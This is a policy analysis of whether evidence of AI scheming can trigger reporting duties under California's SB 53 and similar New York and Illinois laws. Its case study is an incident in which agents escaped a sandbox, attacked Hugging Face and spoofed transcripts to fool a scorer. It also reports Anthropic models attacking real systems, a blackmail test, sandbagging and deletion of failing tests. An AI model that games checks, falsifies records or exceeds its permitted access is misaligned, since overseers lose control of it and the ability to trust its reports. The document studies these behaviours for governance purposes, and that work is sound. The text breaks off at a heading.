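# Evidence of AI scheming as a trigger in regulation and if-then commitments

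## Scheming, triggers and if-then commitments: the background

In AI safety, scheming means that an AI model pursues aims its developer does not intend and hides this from the people who oversee it. Researchers first discussed it as something that might happen during training, but it now concerns rule-makers too. Legislators in several American states and the European Union, and the companies that build the most capable models, have written rules under which a certain behaviour or ability of a model creates a duty, such as notifying an authority or halting development. The condition that creates the duty is called a trigger. An if-then commitment is a developer's advance promise to take stated measures if a model has a stated property.

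The worry behind these texts is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model that schemed well could cause this before anyone noticed. An early signal would therefore be valuable, but it is much less clear whether scheming itself can be that signal.

### What counts as scheming

Researchers define scheming differently, and the differences matter once a legal duty depends on the word. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, require three features: the model is misaligned (its objectives differ from those its developer intended), covert (it conceals its objectives or abilities from human oversight) and strategic (it carries out plans of several steps instead of just reacting). Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, drop the third feature and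 count any covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They call behaviour that shows only misalignment or only concealment "scheming-related". *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools), uses a narrower definition. Its instructions to annotators limit scheming to cases where the agent deliberately hides a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power.

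Suppose a coding agent cannot get a program to pass its tests, so it deletes the failing tests and reports that everything works. Shaffer Shane and colleagues would call this scheming. Balesni and colleagues' answer would depend on how much planning went into it. An annotator for *SchemeArena* would not call it scheming, because the agent was not seeking power or survival. California's SB 53 requires some cases of a model deceiving its developer to be reported, whether or not the model was seeking power, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for reading the laws.

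Several other kinds of bad behaviour can look like scheming. An error, such as miscounting the objects in a photograph, has no unintended aim behind it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew this distinction in a 2025 risk report that covers sabotage but not hallucination, the confident statement of invented facts. An ordinary lie misleads someone but does not hide an aim from the developer. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, mention a game-playing AI that explained its silence to another player by claiming it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

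Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on feedback from human evaluators made models better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. This requires no plan to deceive, because training strengthened whatever the evaluators rewarded.

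Reckless pursuit of a task is harder to tell apart from scheming, because it can cause real damage. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described a cybersecurity exercise that a configuration mistake had left open to the internet. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. Anthropic called this reckless and found no attempt by the model to hide it.

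Real cases can fall between these categories. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described this as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a test, which sounds like plain reward hacking. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had also researched how to forge and delete their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Cheating combined with falsifying records comes close to scheming, even if the agents only wanted a better score.

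### Why scheming is an awkward condition for a rule

A rule about chemical leaks can rely on a gas sensor because gas behaves the same whether or not the sensor is running, but a scheming model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) calls scheming a "convergent strategy" for misaligned models because escaping detection helps such a model achieve its aims, whatever they are. A good test result may therefore mean that the model has no hidden aims, or that it recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common.

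The second difficulty is establishing intent. Developers can't observe a model's aims directly, so they have to infer them from its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows how this inference can go wrong. On 30 July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises. It explained that the models appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, as their chains of thought had repeatedly said. In September Anthropic retracted that explanation. It had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, from various points in the transcript while editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.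 Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs.

Anthropic's first answer was wrong even though it had the transcripts, the model itself and tools for examining the model's internal activity, and the models it was dealing with had not tried to conceal anything. An outside authority would find it much harder to reach the right answer about a model that did conceal things.

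Drafters can partly avoid this problem by writing the rule about outward acts, such as a false log entry or a disabled monitor. But a monitor can go down by accident, and if drafters add the word "deceive" to exclude accidents, the rule depends on intent again.

### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a rule requires a developer to tell the authorities when a model disables its own monitoring. The rule has to define the event, including whether a failed attempt counts and whether the behaviour counts if it happened inside a test that invited it. It also has to specify what evidence is needed, which could be a system log, a passage of the model's reasoning, or a pattern across thousands of runs, and how sure anyone must be. Someone must then judge whether the evidence is good enough, and it matters a great deal whether that is the developer, an outside auditor or a public agency.

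A deadline needs a length and a starting point, which could be the event, its discovery, or the moment somebody concludes that it qualifies. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents at 2 to 15 days, and object that an emergency response may need the information within hours or even minutes.

The last part is the consequence, which distinguishes two kinds of trigger. A reporting trigger requires notifying an authority, while an action threshold requires the developer to change its conduct by adding safeguards, restricting use or halting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes a milder consequence in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), where crossing a threshold may simply mean that a model deserves deeper inspection, with heightened safeguards only in some cases.

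Triggers with more serious consequences should require more evidence. A mistaken report takes up some staff time and may cause some embarrassment, but a mistaken halt can make a company lose a product, and a developer that expects such a loss has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in its own favor. Suspicion can therefore reasonably be enough to trigger a report, while a threshold for action has to withstand challenges from people with a strong interest in disputing it.

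### Karnofsky's account, and why it rests on capabilities

Holden Karnofsky set out the logic of action thresholds in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank where he was a visiting scholar. Under his if-then commitments, if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary to meet that requirement. In his example, a model could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it.

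If-then commitments are appealing partly because people can sign up to them without agreeing on when, or whether, a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it will arrive next year can expect protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive is committing to little more than running tests.

That December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed criteria for the "if" half of an if-then commitment, which it calls a tripwire. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly soon and could plausibly lead to harm. The potential damage should be very large, with a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. The risk should be difficult to mitigate, since easy precautions don't need an elaborate commitment. And the capability should be described precisely enough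 to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could in principle run within a year or so. One example is having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern.

Six tripwires came out of this. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two cyberattacks, one persuasion and one the automation of AI research. Scheming is not among them. Evasion of oversight turns up in a closing list of further possibilities, and there it is an ability. "Rogue" AI, meaning a model that seeks power against its developer's intentions, appears mainly on the "then" side: before AI research speeds up dramatically, he argues, it may be important to have a plan for avoiding and detecting such behaviour. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, which is worth knowing when he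 writes about how such companies should bind themselves.)

Capabilities, meaning what a model is able to do, suit this design because of how they can be tested. A simple test can often rule one out. For example, a model that fails basic questions about biology is unlikely to coach anyone through making a pathogen. Testers can push as hard as they like, with clever prompts or extra training, because an ability that appears only under pressure still counts. Developers can also leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is near. None of this gives certainty. MIRI's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, and Karnofsky concedes that probably nobody will ever fully rule out a tripwire capability.

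Scheming, in the sense that matters for a rule about conduct, is a propensity: what a model tends to do when it has the chance. Balesni and colleagues separate the two in a simple product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

Here "harm" means an unacceptable outcome that a scheming model causes at some point in its life. A capability threshold, an action threshold based on what a model can do, addresses the first factor. It is a sensible early warning because a model must be able to scheme before it does. Once a model clearly has that ability, the first factor is close to one, and the probability of harm depends mainly on the second factor, the model's propensity to scheme. Balesni and colleagues judged the science of propensity too immature to be the main argument for a model's safety.

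Much of what made capabilities convenient as triggers does not carry over to scheming. There is no easier version of scheming that a model could reassuringly fail. Trying hard to elicit the behaviour weakens the evidence, because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note, an experiment that prompts a model to scheme may show only that it can. The buffer is also hard to place, since a propensity is a frequency that shifts with the situation, and it is not obvious what frequency would count as "near" the line. In Anthropic's simulated copy of one of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time and two newer models roughly 30 per cent, and Anthropic was unsure how worrying the lower figure was.

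Scheming also calls for different remedies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding it against theft both keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, but these measures do much less when the model itself is the adversary.

Karnofsky himself says that if-then commitments do not fit every risk. They are for cases where prevention is feasible, and he thinks dangers that build up through many smaller incidents may be better handled by noticing and reacting. Evidence of a propensity to scheme tends to come from such incidents, after a model has already done something. This is a fair argument for having that evidence trigger reports first, and for being slower to make it trigger a halt.

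### From the first policies to the failures of 2026

Developers' policies came before the laws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Deception was already an official concern in late 2023, when a US executive order, which Karnofsky quotes in his primer, raised the possibility of AI permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

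In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and monitor how close its models came to them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risk below the threshold. Companies may base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other relevant factors, which could include propensities. It must also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which would be hard for a threshold based on scheming. The UK government reported that 27 countries at the summit also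 agreed to work on their own shared risk thresholds.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The public rules of 2025 also used capability thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice, companies define risk tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a model's deceptive conduct is covered under the law's reporting duty.

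In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the abilities relevant to loss of control as rudimentary and largely confined to laboratories. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. On 1 September Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described an industry that could no longer guarantee its agents would stay inside their test environments. Later that month Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company's first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. Any reporting deadline that ran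 from the event itself would have expired months earlier.

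## California's SB 53 and its clause on deceptive models

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires AI developers to report certain dangerous events to the state of California, including a model deceiving its own developer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), described it as the first American legislation on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models of the day).

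The statutory name for a reportable event is "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its outputs), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
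3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the first three cases, the harm has already happened. Only the fourth can cover a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, so only the fourth could serve as an early warning.

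SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

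### The fourth category, phrase by phrase

The phrase "uses deceptive techniques" concerns propensity rather than capability, so a model that could fool its monitors but has never tried falls outside the clause. The legislature did not define "deceptive". On a narrow reading, the model must intend to mislead, and the developer has to establish that intent, which Anthropic found hard to do for its own models. On a broad reading, the technique only has to be misleading, so a false log entry would qualify whatever its cause. Neither reading covers a model that openly switches off its monitor and carries on working, because it has subverted monitoring without deceiving anyone. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that notices its monitor has crashed and doesn't mention it.

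The clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer". If a model working for a bank falsified records to get round the bank's own checks, the clause would not apply, because the model would have deceived a customer and not its developer. The drafters could easily have included customers, since their definition of catastrophic risk refers to evading the control of a "developer or user". The clause also rarely applies to models with downloadable weights, because when another company runs such a model on its own machines, the original developer usually has no monitoring there to subvert. The text does not settle whether a model deceives "the developer" when it fools an automated grader or monitor that no employee is watching. The sensible answer is yes, because the company supervises through its software.

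A model meets the condition **"to subvert the controls or monitoring"** if it subverts either one. Controls presumably include permissions, shutdown mechanisms and the isolated environments in which developers run risky tests, and monitoring presumably includes activity logs and automated review of a model's chain of thought. It is less clear whether the condition covers the coding agent that deletes failing tests and reports success. The agent has defeated a check on its code, which may or may not be a control on the agent itself. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is a more important unclear case. Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hid its skill in biology would in effect be loosening the controls on itself. But a developer that preferred not to report this could argue that a test is neither a control nor a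 form of monitoring.

The word "to" is also ambiguous. If it expresses purpose, a failed attempt counts. If it expresses result, the model has to succeed, and the developer would have nothing to report when its monitoring worked.

The clause covers deception only **"outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior."** Researchers deliberately build situations that tempt models to deceive, and without this exemption every successful experiment of that kind could become a reportable incident. The main record of how the bill developed is California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, together with a second analysis under the same title for a hearing on 11 September. Both describe a model that inserted its own code into the computer meant for its replacement, and an Anthropic test in which Claude,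 facing replacement, learned of an engineer's affair and turned to blackmail. In July the committee wrote that the model had blackmailed the engineer, but in September it wrote that the model had "indicated an intent" to do so. The committee acknowledged that all its examples came from research settings, so much of the evidence before legislators was of a kind that would not trigger the clause.

The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of coding or hacking skill, the event can count. The model's beliefs make no difference, so deception during real work is not exempt even if the model mistakes the work for a test. But the drafters left the meaning of "context" open. If a model begins in a staged exercise and ends up acting on live systems, it is unclear when it left the exercise. The developer also decides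 what an evaluation was designed to elicit, and may not have to state this until something has gone wrong.

The phrase **"in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"** narrows the clause the most. If an agent inside an AI company lies to an automated reviewer to get permission to delete some files, it has deceived its developer and got past a control during real work. But the company has to report this only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and few people would say that it does. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent used the same lie to get access to the company's model weights.

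Nearly every word of the phrase requires judgement. "Demonstrates" suggests something close to proof, which is a high bar for requiring only a report. "Increased" has no stated baseline, so it could mean higher than before the event, higher than for the previous model, or higher than in the developer's latest risk assessment. The last reading oddly favours pessimistic developers. If a developer had already assumed that its model would sometimes fool the monitors, an actual case might not raise its risk estimate at all.

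The condition probably requires something beyond the deception itself, such as access to dangerous tools or signs that the model would go further. One could argue that it is nearly always met, because evading a developer's control is itself one of the three forms of catastrophic risk, and a model that defeats monitoring has come closer to doing that. But that reading would make the phrase redundant, and courts usually try to give every phrase some effect. If something more is required, two models could tell the same lie and only the more capable one would trigger a report. In terms of Balesni and colleagues' product, evidence that the model will scheme (the second factor) isn't enough without evidence that harm would follow (the third).

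### How the clause shrank between July and September 2025

That final phrase was added late. In the version before the committee in July 2025, the clause ended with the exemption for evaluations, so a developer would have had to report a model that misled it in order to subvert monitoring, however small the stakes. SB 53 was based on a June 2025 report by a group of experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

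The other categories were wider too. Unauthorised access to model weights counted even if no one was injured, and loss of control counted if it damaged property. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also agreed to add a fifth category requiring developers to report the first time a model reached one of the danger thresholds in their own safety protocols. California would then have received reports on models' capabilities as well as their actions.

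By September the fifth category was gone. According to the committee's analysis that month, legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, dropped independent audits that were to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis's list of changes does not single out the new condition on deception.

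Industry groups had objected to the earlier wording. In July a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that companies might be investigated over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". That complaint does not fit the July clause on deception very well, because the clause concerned only what a model had done. The September version added a forecast of what might follow.

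Some filter for severity makes sense. Developers run agents on a huge number of tasks, and if they had to report every small lie an agent told a monitor, the state could receive too many trivial reports to handle. But the change reduces the number of reports by making the trigger harder to apply, and the developer is the one who applies it.

The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

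### Who reports, when, and what happens next

Any frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, must report incidents. Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of the developer "discovering" the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped to create a bioweapon, and noted that the developer would still have to file the 15-day report.

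Starting the 15-day clock at discovery works well for incidents found late, like the January incident that Anthropic found only in August. It works less well for the fourth category. A developer may know within an hour that a model falsified a log, then spend weeks deciding whether this demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it finished deciding. Industry groups worried instead that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. The enacted law partly addresses this concern by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

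The codified section, available on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a developer's report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers do not have to attach logs or transcripts, so the agency mostly sees the developer's interpretation. The portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also takes confidential reports from members of the public. The agency must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

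Few people will read these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. The agency or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the agency must also produce an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the summary may have to omit much of the detail to protect their identities.

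The clause triggers only a duty to report, and the act does not let the agency order a developer to restrict or halt a model after reading a report. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study for the American Enterprise Institute, defends the general approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

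A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid an incident would be breaking the law, but the act sets no fine for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The business groups nonetheless called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

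In practice the state depends on the developer to report honestly or on an insider to come forward. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, including by failing to report. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The September amendments removed this protection for contractors, and the committee pointed out that this would exclude outside auditors and red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave).

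### Two other ways the law reaches models that subvert oversight

The act also requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This wording is broader than the fourth category because it includes models that circumvent oversight openly and does not exempt evidence from staged evaluations.

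Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The results of a red-team experiment, which can't by themselves trigger an incident report, could reach the state this way. The July version of the bill would have made developers publish these assessments, but the enacted version makes the summaries confidential. The law doesn't specify how much a summary must contain, so a developer could meet the duty with a few general paragraphs.

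A large developer must also "comply with" its published framework, and the Attorney General can seek the same penalty of up to $1 million if it does not. This gives legal force to if-then commitments that used to be voluntary. If a developer's framework says it will restrict a model after finding signs of scheming, and it finds such signs but does not restrict the model, it has broken California law even if no critical safety incident occurred. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has since relied on this rule. The rule is the closest SB 53 comes to an action threshold for scheming, but the threshold exists only if a developer has chosen to write one.

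The act's weak point is that it does not require a threshold for deceptive behaviour. A developer may also change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking a commitment gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones, since precise ones are easier to break. The Chamber of Commerce coalition made a related argument in July, saying that developers should not be "beholden" to particular safety measures just because they had published them.

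### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted much the same scheme. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill, with independent audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final act has no audit requirement and lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how the amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could in principle use that power to clarify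 phrases in the deception clause that California's legislature left open.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its definitions closely track those in the other two laws. The enacted text, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, sets the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, more than 50 people or $1 billion. The clause on deceptive models in the earlier version engrossed by the state Senate, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's word for word, including the final condition. So the narrowing that California's legislators made in September 2025 has spread with the rest of the template.

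The main differences concern timing and checking:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Lower than in the original bill | $1 million, then $3 million |

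The New York dates and deadline come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The Illinois dates and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the Illinois deadline comes from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Of the three laws, only California's was in force during the incidents of July 2026. From January 2027, a developer working in all three states will in practice have 72 hours to report an incident, since it could hardly report to New York and Illinois and delay reporting to California.

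How much stricter the 72-hour deadline is depends on when the time starts to run. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quoted a description of the New York rule in which the time runs from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred. That description predates the final amendments, but under such a rule a developer could delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. In the engrossed Illinois version, the time starts earlier, once the developer learns facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This suits the fourth category better, because a developer can't postpone the deadline just by withholding its own conclusion. However, the facts must still support a reasonable belief about catastrophic risk as well as about deception.

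Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed version, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

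Such an auditor could find out whether a company had ignored its own commitments about models that evade oversight, but it is less certain to catch an unreported incident. In the engrossed text, the audit covers the section on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. The auditor would examine incident reporting only indirectly, because a framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company could follow that procedure, conclude each time that the deception did not demonstrate enough additional risk, and pass the audit.

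## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of the California clause

California's clause on deceptive models had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. That left the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. State officials and journalists concluded that the law did not require a report, and two legal analysts thought this was arguably right. But they gave different reasons, and most of them had spoken before the most relevant evidence came out.

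### From the first notes to the disclosure

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began in May during training runs in which some agents needed files they could not reach. One agent left a note asking for a missing file on an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May some agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board activity and the forbidden internet access.

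On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. A security alert the next day led staff to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down. OpenAI then found the intrusion, took the service offline, replaced it, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents were posting messages on the replacement.

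ExploitGym gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to capture a "flag", a secret piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. It had confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

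On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and they copied private data and code. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running for reasons that remain unclear, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

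Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. On 20 July the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI went public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes a statement in which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

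So the victim knew about the attack before the developer did. SB 53's deadline, which runs from discovery, does little good if the developer's monitoring misses the incident.

### What the outside investigators could see

Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They worked with roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

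OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards of May and the further compromise of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, or how training had produced the behaviour. They couldn't run the research model that drove most of the attack. OpenAI could redact anything it had not already made public, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

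The investigators also could not read most of the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland, false description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol in any outright lies, but they were not confident that they would have. Their negative findings, such as how rarely agents tried to fool people, therefore deserve less trust than their positive ones, which rest on specific passages that someone can check.

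The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One dismissed the problem with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but they found no agent that had done so.

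### Deceiving a scorer that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these and received full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a second check would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had no such check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 had expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it.

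The same mistaken belief led agents to falsify records. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries. For example, one agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had arranged for something else to run. Agents shared the method with one another and improved it over several days, until they could make the record show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler false entries, since successful falsification would be hard to see. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite the earlier part of its transcript.

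OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts can be true if the graders and monitors see different records from those transcripts, but neither account establishes that they do.

The two accounts largely agree on the target of the deception. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, the aim was always to trick the automated scorer. Agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies, including by faking the signals that OpenAI's infrastructure used to confirm that its machines were healthy. Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak, and the clearest examples concerned staff at Hugging Face. The agents also made no apparent effort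 to disguise their chains of thought, which openly set out their plans to deceive. This is odd for scheming, since anyone at OpenAI who had read the reasoning would have found the plan.

### Running the facts through the clause

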